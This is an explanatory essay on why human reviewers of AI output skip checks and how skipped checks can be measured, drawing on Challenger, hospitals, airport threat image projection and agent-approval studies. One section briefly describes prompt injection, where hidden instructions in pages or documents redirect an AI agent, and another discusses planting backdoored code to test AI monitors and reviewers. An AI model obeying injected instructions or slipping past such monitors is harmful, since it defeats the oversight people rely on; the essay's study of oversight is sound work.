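A person who has time to check only 90 of 400 decisions doesn't have to approve the other 310. She can leave them in the queue, pass them to a manager or mark them as unchecked. Even when she can't follow a rule to check everything, she can usually follow a rule against recording checks that never took place. If she signs all 400 as reviewed, the false signatures can reasonably be called violations, whether or not the missing checks are. They also mislead her managers, who will see 400 completed reviews and conclude that one person can handle the work. The pharmacist who closed the shop instead of skipping more accuracy checks showed that the workload was too much for one person, and a second pharmacist arrived.

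This reply depends on the reviewer realistically being able to refuse. Some software offers only "approve" and "reject", and rejecting 310 decisions unread would be no more honest than approving them. The reviewer may fear for her job. In a hospital, a delay can hurt the patient more than an unchecked letter would. If she reports the problem and her manager tells her to carry on, most of the responsibility moves to the manager.

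The organisation can make refusal unnecessary by limiting each reviewer's load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting this limit according to the risk of the work. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important AI agents or bring in more reviewers. With a limit of 90 decisions a shift, the insurance company would need at least five reviewers for its 400 decisions, or would have to decide openly which ones can go out without a human check.

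## How does skipping a check become normal practice?

A doctor who signs thirty letters unread on one busy afternoon may go back to checking them the next morning. If she and her colleagues keep signing letters unread, a situational violation has become a routine one. The best-known explanation for this kind of change comes from an accident in which the people involved mostly followed the rules.

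### Accepting the damage at NASA

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket joint, letting hot gas burn through. Earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings, and engineers at the company that built the boosters had argued against launching in the cold. A presidential commission's report gave the impression that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

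The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct by an organisation. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes finding that it did not fit. More than a year into the work, she examined the three most controversial apparent violations and found that the actions had complied with NASA's rules. For instance, a "launch constraint" on the boosters required an extra review before the flight, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review. A manager had repeatedly waived a launch constraint, and the commissioners took this to mean that he had ignored it.

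Vaughan found the same sequence in one launch decision after another. Engineers found damage after a flight, officially treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, formally accepted the risk and flew again. When the next flight succeeded, that acceptance became a precedent, so the engineers gradually accepted more damage. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. "Deviance" referred to the seals, which were not behaving as designed, rather than to the conduct of the staff. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves written the earlier risk assessments.

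NASA's reviews did not stop the process, partly because detail was lost as information moved up the levels of review. At the lowest level, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the material was down to two pages and ten minutes. Alarming words had also become routine. An engineer's 1985 memo warned of "catastrophe", but NASA officially used that word to classify the possible failure of more than 700 shuttle parts.

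Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident was a mistake, not misconduct. She relied partly on what staff said after the accident, when they had good reason to claim they had followed procedure, but she also used waivers and risk charts from before it. The pattern outlasted the people involved. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the investigators' report echoed the findings on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

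In the hypothetical hospital, the equivalent would be a safety committee that reviews every wrong dose that reaches a patient. Suppose it accepts ten cases one year, fifteen the next and twenty-five the year after, comparing each total with the previous year's. The doctors could follow the policy fully throughout. This differs from a doctor who stops opening the chart, because she breaks a rule and nobody has analysed the risk.

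### Cost, effort and the edge of safe work

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how practice can become dangerous without anyone deciding that it should. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes three limits on work. The organisation fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to reduce effort. People constantly try small changes in how they do the job, and they tend to keep the ones that save time or money. Practice therefore moves towards the limit of safety and may eventually cross it.

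Rasmussen did not think written rules were a good standard for judging this behaviour. People usually write a rule with a single task in mind, but workers have to follow it while doing several at once. He argued that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by working in the usual way.

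The limit of safety is also hard to see. Hazardous workplaces usually have several defences, so breaking one has no immediate visible effect. Suppose the hospital's doctors catch 80 per cent of wrong doses and a pharmacist independently catches 90 per cent of the rest. Of the 200 wrong doses a year, 4 reach patients. If the doctors stop checking, the number rises to 20, which few doctors would notice. If the pharmacist has also stopped, because the doctors' signatures look reassuring, all 200 reach patients. Whether a doctor can safely skip a check depends on what the pharmacist is doing, which the doctor may not know.

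Rasmussen saw this in the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster. People in different parts of the operation, from cargo to scheduling, had each tried to save time or money, and none could see how their decisions combined. He drew on court reports from several such accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. This is a weakness in the evidence, because courts don't investigate organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe. His model explains why practice might drift, but not at what rate.

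### Violations that organisations find useful

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, adapted Rasmussen's model to hospitals with several colleagues in 2006. He paid more attention to the benefits of breaking rules than Rasmussen did. Many violations get more work done, make staff happier and do no obvious harm, so managers tolerate them and sometimes encourage them. The organisation tacitly accepts a range of violations that depart from the written procedure but stop short of conduct that everybody would condemn.

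*Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (English and Vincent, 2026) explains how this band changes under pressure. At first, staff know they are departing from good practice and may return to it when the pressure eases. If the pressure continues, the shortcuts become entrenched and staff take larger ones. Where no harm is apparent, or nobody measures it, the risks become invisible. Amalberti called the dangerous region beyond the tolerated band the "Forbidden Space".

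English and Vincent think that name doesn't fit hospitals with too few staff and supplies, where people may have no choice but to work in the forbidden region every day. They use newborn care to illustrate a scale of decline. Near the top, nurses under pressure agree to measure the vital signs of stable babies less often. Further down, they miss identity checks before treatment. The scale doesn't measure how any one hospital declined, but it separates a planned reduction in checking from the loss of a check that protects against serious harm.

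The sociologist Niklas Luhmann made a more general version of Amalberti's point. As *Scaling the social dynamics of useful rule breaking* explains, Luhmann used the term "functional illegality" for conduct that breaks an organisation's formal rules but helps the organisation work. A manager who depends on such conduct has little reason to investigate it.

The three accounts suggest different things to look for on the doctor's ward. Vaughan would look at how the hospital came to regard wrong doses as an acceptable risk. Rasmussen would look at what the doctors gain by skipping the check, and at which other defences hide the effect of skipping it. Amalberti would ask who knows that the letters go unread and benefits from it. All three explanations could apply at once.

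### Why experience teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose the hospital's tool improves until only 1 per cent of its letters contain a wrong dose, and that a tenth of those cause harm that the doctor hears about. If she never checks, the chance that she hears of harm from any one letter is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in 1,000 approvals. If a check takes four minutes, she saves about 67 hours for each harm that comes to her attention.

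Suppose a doctor signs 1,000 letters a year without checking them, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm that she hears about. Her chance of hearing of no harm that year is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. A colleague who checks every letter and catches 80 per cent of the wrong doses has an 82 per cent chance, which is only about twice as high. If ten doctors stopped checking, three or four of them would probably hear of no harm in a year and notice only that they had saved time.

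Her 1,000 letters without known harm are decent evidence that the tool isn't terrible. If harm came to her attention once in every 333 letters on average, she would have only a 5 per cent chance of hearing of none in 1,000. But she can't tell from this record whether the tool is perfect or gets 1 per cent of doses wrong.

When she stops checking, she also loses most of her evidence that the letters contain errors. Of 1,000 letters, ten have a wrong dose. Her careful colleague finds eight of them, about one every six or seven weeks, and each is a reminder of why the check exists. The doctor who never checks hears about one of the ten. NASA's engineers, by contrast, inspected the boosters after flights, saw the damage and explained it away.

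More accurate AI makes it even harder for doctors to learn from experience that skipping checks can cause harm. If only one letter in 1,000 had a wrong dose, a doctor who never checked would hear of harm once in 10,000 letters, or about once in ten years, and most doctors would have changed jobs before then.

### What colleagues and managers do

People also learn shortcuts from each other. *‘Broken hospital windows’* (Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite, 2018) describes research on why hospital staff fail to wash their hands. Junior staff often did what their seniors did, and people felt uncomfortable challenging a colleague who hadn't washed.

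Amalberti and three colleagues tracked compliance with a new rule on an anaesthesia ward for a year. The day before surgery, anaesthetists had to record which drugs they planned to use and how they would manage the patient's airway. They recorded 62 per cent of the required items before the rule and 78 per cent just after it. Compliance remained reasonably good for six months but had almost returned to its original level by twelve months. Churruca and colleagues note that the decline seems to have begun with senior staff.

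The details fit all the explanations so far. Ignoring the rule harmed no patients, so the doctors had no bad experience to learn from. Compliance was worse for Monday operations, which required a visit on Sunday, when a single anaesthetist covered everything. One anaesthetist refused to come back on a Sunday for a patient who had arrived late, and after discussing this the staff decided the rule wasn't absolutely necessary. But another anaesthetist kept following it all year. With only four doctors in the comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from copying. The rule was also about paperwork, which staff may drop more readily than a check they believe in.

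Once a shortcut is common, it can work like a rule. *Travelling models and the challenge of pragmatic contexts and practical norms*, a paper on maternal health that draws on research in Niger, uses the term "practical norms" for the unwritten rules behind health workers' departures from official ones, which are fairly predictable. A newcomer can learn the practical norm without learning the official rule. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that staff in their pharmacy study who followed the local norm may have broken procedure without knowing it. The skip rate on a ward could therefore stay the same while ten doctors who knowingly break a policy are gradually replaced by ten who have never heard of it.

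Managers can spread a shortcut without mentioning it. If they praise the doctor who finishes her letters by noon and question the one who is still checking hers at four, both will conclude that speed matters more than checking.

### Do "broken windows" spread in hospitals?

A stronger claim is that breaking one rule encourages people to break others. It comes from criminology, where James Wilson and George Kelling argued that if nobody repairs a broken window, people will soon break the rest. People who see litter, graffiti and other disorder supposedly conclude that nobody is in control and expect to get away with more. Churruca and colleagues proposed that clutter or poor hand hygiene in hospitals might likewise lead to more serious violations.

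Some evidence links untidy workplaces to rule-breaking. In one experiment, academics dropped more litter when their common kitchen was untidy, even when someone was watching. In a survey of hospital staff, those who saw their workplace as clean and orderly were much more likely to report safe working practices.

Neither finding establishes the effect. Littering in a kitchen is very different from skipping a drug check. The survey result could mean that well-run hospitals are both tidier and safer, or that contented staff answer both questions favourably. People also disagree about what counts as disorder, and research on neighbourhoods suggests that racial and class stereotypes affect what they see. As of 2018, Churruca and colleagues knew of no direct test in hospitals, and pointed out that making a ward disorderly to see whether staff break more rules would be unethical.

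The hand-washing research is better evidence, but it shows only that people copy violations of the same rule, not that seeing one rule broken leads them to break others. For AI review, it supports the worry that a new doctor will sign letters unread if the consultants do. It gives much less reason to think that doctors on that ward will also stop checking AI-drafted prescriptions.

### Rehberger and Brandwine on AI

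Two security specialists have applied Vaughan's phrase to AI. Johann Rehberger did so in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that the output of language models is inherently unreliable, so software should treat it as untrusted and check it before acting on it, but vendors and developers let agents act on it directly. When nothing goes wrong, a temporary shortcut becomes normal practice. Competition and the wish to save money speed this up.

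Rehberger worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. He says that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". This problem is worse than the doctor's because attackers choose when to strike, so a long run without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has tried. Wrong doses turn up at a roughly steady rate, so a long run without one is at least weak evidence that they are rare. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post about Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes serious economic damage that makes headlines.

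Rehberger gives examples of agents doing damage, but no measurements of trust over time. Models have become more reliable, so some of the extra trust is justified. To show drift, he would need evidence that vendors relaxed their safeguards faster than the risks fell. He also points out that vendors ship agents while warning users that these agents might compromise their systems. The warnings resemble the phrase "acceptable risk", which appeared on NASA's charts so routinely that it no longer alarmed anyone.

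In a June 2026 interview for *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, compared approving an agent's actions to working among hospital alarms. On the first day, a nurse runs to every alarm. After enough false ones, she stops responding, and eventually she misses a real one. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to decline in the same way, from a good job to an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it, and not use it at high speed.

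He offers no figures, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that don't have to wait for people. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer commands as a session went on, which supports his claim, although they approved most of the dangerous commands from the start.

The two men use the same phrase but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Rehberger counts skipping human oversight as part of the drift, while Brandwine thinks much of this oversight was never going to work. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, too, now has people oversee its security agents without approving every action. A company that removes an approval step because nothing has gone wrong so far is drifting in the way Rehberger describes. But if it replaces the step with a check that catches more planted faults, it has improved its defences.

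### Vaughan's process or ordinary habituation?

Brandwine's description sounds more like habituation than like what happened at NASA. In habituation, a person responds less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. It can set in within an hour and doesn't require colleagues, managers or competitive pressure. Anthropic's testers were strangers doing a short job, so they could hardly have developed a shared norm during a session. NASA's engineers made their decisions over years, and they examined the O-ring damage instead of tuning it out.

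The distinction matters in practice because a rest or a change of task might help a habituated reviewer but would do little about a norm that the whole team shares. To tell habituation from a shared norm, an employer would need records of the same reviewers over many months, including when each person joined, which team they joined and how much work was waiting.

| Main cause | A new reviewer starts out | After two weeks' holiday | When the workload falls |
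|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Careful in any team | Checks more for a while | Little change, unless prompts become much rarer |
| Workload | As careful as the queue allows | Checks as before | Checks more |
| Group norm | Careful at first, but soon matches the team | Checks as before | Checks as before |

Real cases will be less clear-cut, because a habit that began under pressure can continue after the pressure ends. The anaesthesia ward shows how such records might help. Compliance there held for six months and then dropped. This looks more like a change of norm than habituation alone, which would probably have produced a steady decline from the start.

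Shorter review times alone would not be enough to show that reviewers are checking less, because people get faster with practice. Higher approval rates would not be enough either. Yu and colleagues found that people approved more of the AI agents' code in their later reviews, but the code may have improved. The employer would have to plant faults regularly and see whether reviewers caught fewer of them over time. Assigning new staff to teams at random would also help, since careless people may prefer careless teams.

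Evidence of Vaughan's process would appear more in documents than in reviewers' clicks. The software company that He and colleagues studied eventually began approving some changes automatically, which could be drift or a sensible change of method. Minutes of the meetings where managers made that decision would help to establish which it was. If managers had raised the permitted share of unreviewed changes from 5 to 10 to 30 per cent, each time because the previous quarter had passed without a serious failure, then no reviewer would have broken a rule, but the process would closely resemble what happened at NASA.

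## Can skipped checks be told apart from honest misses in the records?

Meeting minutes may show that managers relaxed a rule, but not whether a particular reviewer read what they approved. Most records of a failed check show only that the reviewer let a fault through. That is enough to calculate the reviewer failure rate, *F*, but many combinations of skipped checks and honest misses produce the same *F*.

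Rearranging *F* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* gives

*s* = (*F* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

The testers Anthropic hired blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, so their *F* was 0.864.

| If the miss rate *m* was | the skip rate *s* was |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.864 | 0 |

Every row fits the result equally well. In the first row, testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands without reading them and recognised the danger in all the others. In the last row, they read every command but failed to recognise 86 per cent of the dangerous ones.

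According to the formula, misses caused more than half of the failures only if testers who read a dangerous command missed the danger more than 76 per cent of the time. That is a high rate for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, although we don't know how well the testers understood them.

During a session, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked, (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*), fell from about 17 to about 5 per cent. If *m* stayed constant, whatever its value, the share of commands that testers actually checked fell by about 70 per cent. But tired people also read less well, so a rise in *m* may explain part of the decline.

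### Approval and override rates

Employers often don't know even *F*. They know only how often reviewers approve the AI's output and how often they override it. Suppose a share *p* of the outputs is faulty, and reviewers wrongly object to a share *a* of the correct ones. The override rate is then

*R* = *p*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Claude Code users refused 3 per cent of permission prompts. Very different reviewers could produce that figure, as these made-up cases show.

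| Faulty outputs (*p*) | Faults let through (*F*) | Correct outputs refused (*a*) | Override rate (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 70% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 86.4% | 2.9% | 3% |

The reviewers in the first row are perfect, while those in the last row catch few faults and mostly refuse harmless outputs.

Once the employer knows the AI's fault rate, it can use the override rate to calculate the minimum share of faults that reviewers miss. Reviewers can't have caught more faults than they made overrides, so the share missed, *F*, must be at least 1 − *R*/*p*, where *R* is the override rate and *p* is the fault rate. If an audit finds that 10 per cent of outputs are faulty and reviewers override 3 per cent of outputs, they are missing at least 70 per cent of the faults.

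Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends this kind of comparison. He adds that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, but that is too strong when faults are rare. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, even a perfect reviewer has an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing to override in 200 outputs.

To estimate *p*, someone has to examine a random sample of outputs separately from the ordinary review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each sampled output, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects were found later. Defects found later give only a minimum for *p*, because some defects are never found.

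### Review times

A review time can be so short that the check must have been skipped. Cigna's doctors, for example, spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to open and consider a patient's file. Most review times are less clear-cut, so researchers look for two groups of reviews, one fast and one slow.

Wu and colleagues did this to remove careless answers from their survey of developers. They saw two clusters in the completion times of 379 respondents and fitted a mixture of two bell-shaped curves to the times on a logarithmic scale. This fitted much better than a single curve. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group, so they discarded the 251 responses that took less than 13 minutes. This cutoff would also have removed a careful respondent who took 12 minutes.

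This method needs two visible clusters. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, propose one that doesn't, for finding students who answer test questions too quickly to have considered them. It tries every possible cut-off time and picks the one that reveals most about whether the answers were right. The measure is mutual information,

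*I* = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about whether an answer was right, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether it came before or after the cut-off.

An employer could apply the same method to seeded faults, which are known faults placed among real items. Suppose reviewers decide on 100 of them. They catch none of the 60 they decide on within three seconds and 20 of the other 40. A cut-off at three seconds yields 0.32 bits of information. If 30 of the fast decisions took under a second, a cut-off at one second yields only 0.12 bits, so the method selects three seconds. Treating the fast decisions as skipped checks gives a skip rate of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.5 among the remaining 40.

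Holopainen and colleagues warn that the best cut-off may sort students by something other than effort, for example by separating fast, weak students from slow, strong ones. In a hospital, it might separate junior doctors who check quickly and badly from consultants who take their time. Any single cut-off also forces people who skim into one group or the other.

Even a correct cut-off doesn't explain why someone was fast. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) notes that rapid guessing is common both in important exams with tight time limits and in tests that don't matter to the student. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) estimates when each person's speed changes during a session, but lists effort, fatigue, a new strategy and time limits as possible causes.

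Better software can shorten reviews too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A manager who saw only the shorter times might wrongly conclude that reviewers had started skipping checks.

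### What reviewers opened and looked at

Software can log whether a reviewer opened a file, scrolled to the end or ran a test. These logs are better evidence that a check was skipped than that it was done. A doctor who never opened the chart can't have compared it with the letter, unless she had a printed copy or had read the chart earlier. But a record that she opened it doesn't show that she looked at the doses.

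Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. No single behaviour reliably distinguished good oversight from bad. Some users had kept prompting the AI and approving its actions while caring only whether the final result worked. One watched YouTube while a coding agent ran, which a timer could record as a long period of supervision. Short prompts could reflect carelessness or a well-defined task.

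In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched screens of 24 letters for a rare T or O. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32 per cent of the targets. They never looked at the target in 17.8 per cent of the trials that had one, and in about another 14 per cent they looked straight at it without recognising it.

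The targets the students never looked at were not clearly skipped checks, because the students had searched, typically looking at 16 or 17 of the 24 letters before correctly reporting that there was no target. A doctor who compares six of the eight doses in a letter and then signs it is in a similar position. Whether her failure counts towards *s* or *m* depends on how much of the letter she had to examine for it to count as a check. Eye tracking also can't show whether she compared the numbers she looked at.

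### Faults that nobody could miss

Seeding AI outputs with faults of varying difficulty can distinguish skipped checks from honest misses without anyone watching the reviewer. If a fault is obvious to everyone who does the check, reviewers who let it through probably skipped the check.

Suppose the hospital seeds 100 unmistakable faults and 100 subtle ones, and its doctors let through 30 of the unmistakable faults and 58 of the subtle ones. If doctors who check always catch the unmistakable faults, the share of checks skipped, *s*, is 0.30. The miss rate for subtle faults when doctors do check is then (0.58 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.40. If a few doctors checked but missed an unmistakable fault, *s* is a little lower and the miss rate for subtle faults a little higher.

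A doctor who is signing without checking might still notice the wrong patient's name at the top of a letter, which would make the skip rate look too low. A better test is a drug that looks ordinary in the letter but does not appear in the chart. Only a doctor who opens the chart can find this fault, and any doctor who compares the letter with the chart should notice it. The calculation assumes that doctors skip checking letters with unmistakable and subtle faults equally often, which is reasonable only if the letters look alike until someone opens the chart.

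Anthropic's dangerous commands come close to this kind of test if they were as clear as the company suggests. Its classifier examined all of them and missed 11 per cent. If testers who read a command did equally well, their skip rate was about 0.85. But some testers may not have recognised the danger, and others may have ignored it because it was only a test. Commands of graded difficulty would have helped with the first problem but not the second.

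### Seeded threats at airports

Airports have used seeded faults on a large scale for years. Under threat image projection (TIP), software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. A security screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. According to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's auditors at GAO, managers must review the results every month and retrain anyone who scores below a target. The system depends on airports sending in their results, and GAO reports that the US security agency had to follow up with some that hadn't.

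TIP scores predict how well screeners find real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million seeded threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

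Screeners did better on the seeded threats than in the covert tests, partly because some seeded threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these threat images. They judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

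The visible flaws seem to have had only a small effect on scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that without threats at odd angles to the rest of the bag, the miss rate at one airport would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Even if all those misses came from screeners who hadn't looked, the skip rate for seeded threats would be below 13 per cent. A low overall miss rate (*F*) limits both the skip rate (*s*) and the miss rate among screeners who looked (*m*), while a high one such as 0.864 barely limits either.

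CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which the share of threats found dropped by 2 per cent after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell increasingly fast. The pattern looks more like fatigue than a decision to stop looking, though the hit rate alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

Seeding faults can itself improve detection, because people look harder for things they find more often. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, adding extra trials with known targets and feedback raised the share of real targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. But in another of their experiments, people got no better at finding a type of target that never appeared in the extra trials.

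The participants were students looking for letters, and a quarter of the trials were seeded, whereas airports seed 1 to 4 per cent of bags, so the effect on real screeners could be much smaller. But an employer that seeds faults should expect the measured *F* to be somewhat lower than before seeding began, and should not assume that other kinds of fault have become easier to catch.

### Seeded faults in AI review

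Seeding in AI review is still mostly limited to experiments and proposals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies plant flaws, such as code changes with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' work and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

This would measure how safe the whole system is, but not how well the people in it check. If 5 per cent of the flaws get through, the monitors may have caught 90 per cent and the reviewers half of the rest, or the monitors may have caught 95 per cent and the reviewers none. The company would need to report each stage separately and test reviewers on flaws the monitors had not flagged.

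*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a mathematical illustration in which an organisation with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works. When the checker first fails, detection drops to 21.5 per cent because the organisation has stopped paying for its staff to practise. The paper therefore recommends testing what people can detect without the tool, with each test tied to a specific kind of error.

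Seeded faults may also be easier or harder to catch than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's real faults by their miss rate on independently seeded faults. If the hospital's doctors let through 20 per cent of seeded wrong doses but an audit finds they let through 40 per cent of the tool's own, the ratio is 2, and the seeded test gives only half the miss rate for the tool's real errors.

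A small organisation may also struggle to seed enough faults. Buser and colleagues found that each airport screener had to see about 100 seeded threats before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Scores used to decide whether someone needs retraining should be more reliable than that, and reaching 80 per cent took 214 threats on average. If the hospital seeded faults in 2.9 per cent of letters, the rate at that airport, a doctor who signs 1,000 letters a year would take over three years to see 100. The hospital could estimate much sooner how often its doctors as a group miss seeded faults, but it couldn't fairly rank individual doctors.

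### Changing the incentives

If reviewers catch many more faults when more is at stake, they were probably capable of catching them all along. A doctor offered a bonus for each fault she catches might start opening the chart, but she wouldn't immediately learn how kidney disease affects a dose. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work more carefully and accepted low-stakes output more readily.

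Suppose Anthropic had offered its testers a bonus and their *F* had fallen from 0.864 to 0.5. If the bonus ended all skipping and changed nothing else, *m* would be 0.5, and the skip rate without the bonus would have been 0.73. But a bonus would probably also make testers read more carefully, so their ordinary miss rate would be higher than 0.5 and their ordinary skip rate lower than 0.73. If some testers kept skipping despite the bonus, that would instead make the 0.73 estimate too low.

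The experiment would also have to penalise false alarms, because otherwise a tester could earn every bonus by refusing everything. If the bonus had no effect, the testers might lack the necessary knowledge, or the bonus might be too small.

### Evidence of intent

All of these methods can at best show that someone skipped a check, not that they knowingly broke a rule.

Confidential interviews can help, because some people readily admit to deliberate shortcuts. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted to knowingly not checking properly and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A third noticed the problem only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. So an admission is fairly good evidence of a deliberate skip, but a person who sincerely denies one may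 not have noticed it.

Watching people work shows what they do but not why, and it may change what they do. Becker and colleagues cite research in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall. Werfelman reported that even safety observers in airline cockpits have to infer intent from behaviour.

An employer can still combine several records to build a reasonable case that someone skipped checks. Suppose a doctor let through nine of ten obvious faults without opening the chart, had completed training on the policy the month before and had few letters waiting. It would be hard to blame misreading, ignorance of the rule or lack of time. But she might have believed that the pharmacist's check satisfied the policy, so the hospital would have to ask her.

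## What failure rate should be assumed for a human reviewer?

For planning, an organisation that has never tested its reviewers with seeded faults can reasonably assume that they let through 37 per cent of faulty outputs when comparing an AI's output with a written source. For work that requires judgement, such as code review, 65 per cent is more realistic. The evidence for both figures is thin, especially for the skip rate.

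### Choosing the rates

| Case | Skip rate *s* | Miss rate *m* | Reviewer failure rate *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Middle, comparing with a source | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Middle, using judgement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

The miss rate of 0.5 has the best support because it comes from experiments in which people reviewed AI output. Most of those results were between about 0.33 and 0.6. The miss rates of 0.1 and 0.05 come from the judgement of Swain and Guttmann, two experts on nuclear plants. They estimated 0.1 for a routine check with written materials, and 0.05 is the bottom of their range.

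The skip rate of 0.3 is mostly a judgement too. It matches Swain and Guttmann's estimate of how often maintenance workers don't use a written procedure, but their range was 0.05 to 0.9. At the software company that doubled its output, 32 per cent of code changes had no human review. This figure is similar, but it covers all changes, not just faulty ones, and includes some that the company had allowed to go without review.

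The skip rate of 0.05 is a guess about a workplace that tests its reviewers and acts on the results. The skip rate of 0.7 is roughly what the testers Anthropic hired would have had if they missed half of the dangerous commands they read, but nobody measured what share of those they missed.

Results from other trades suggest that these cases are not too pessimistic. The pairs of staff in the Lausanne morphine exercise had failure rates of 0.37 to 0.45. Airport screeners missed about 12 per cent of seeded threats at one airport and 21 per cent of the items in covert tests at another. The low case is slightly below both airport miss rates, so a plan that relies on it needs its own evidence. Failure rates could also be worse than the high case, since Cigna's doctors could have opened at most one file in a hundred.

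### The middle case in full

Take 100 faulty outputs that the reviewer is supposed to compare with a written source. She approves 30 without a real check. She checks the other 70 and misses the fault in 7, so 37 get through:

*F* = 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.37.

If she had perfect skill but still skipped the same checks, she would miss 30 of the 100 faults, and *F* would be 0.30. If she did every check with her present skill, she would miss 10, and *F* would be 0.10. She would therefore catch 27 more faults than she does now by ending the skipping, but only 7 more by perfecting her skill.

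The balance changes when the work takes judgement. With *m* at 0.5, perfect skill would still leave 0.30, but perfect compliance would leave 0.50.

### When skipping matters more than missing

By the formula for *F*, skipping causes more failures than missing when

*s* > (1 − *s*)*m*.

Moving the terms in *s* to one side gives *s*(1 + *m*) > *m*, or

*s* > *m*/(1 + *m*).

The crossover is 0.09 when *m* is 0.1 and 0.33 when *m* is 0.5. It cannot exceed 0.5, because a reviewer who skips more than half of the faulty outputs lets through more by skipping than by missing.

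The middle case for comparisons is well above its crossover, so skipping dominates there even if the true skip rate is 0.1 rather than the assumed 0.3. The middle case for judgement is just below its crossover, so a small change in either rate could make skipping dominate there too. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the answer depends on what counts as a check. Missing dominates if generic tests count, and skipping dominates otherwise.

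Removing the less common cause of failure sometimes prevents more failures. Ending all skipping lowers *F* by *s*(1 − *m*), because the reviewer would still miss some of the faults she used to skip. Ending all misses lowers *F* by (1 − *s*)*m*. The first reduction is larger only when *s* is greater than *m*. Suppose *s* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.5. In every 100 faulty outputs, skipping then causes 40 failures and missing causes 30, but ending all skipping would prevent only 20 failures, while ending all misses would prevent 30.

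### Adding a second reviewer

If a second reviewer with the same rates checked everything the first one approved, and their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.14. The dependence equations from human reliability analysis give higher probabilities.

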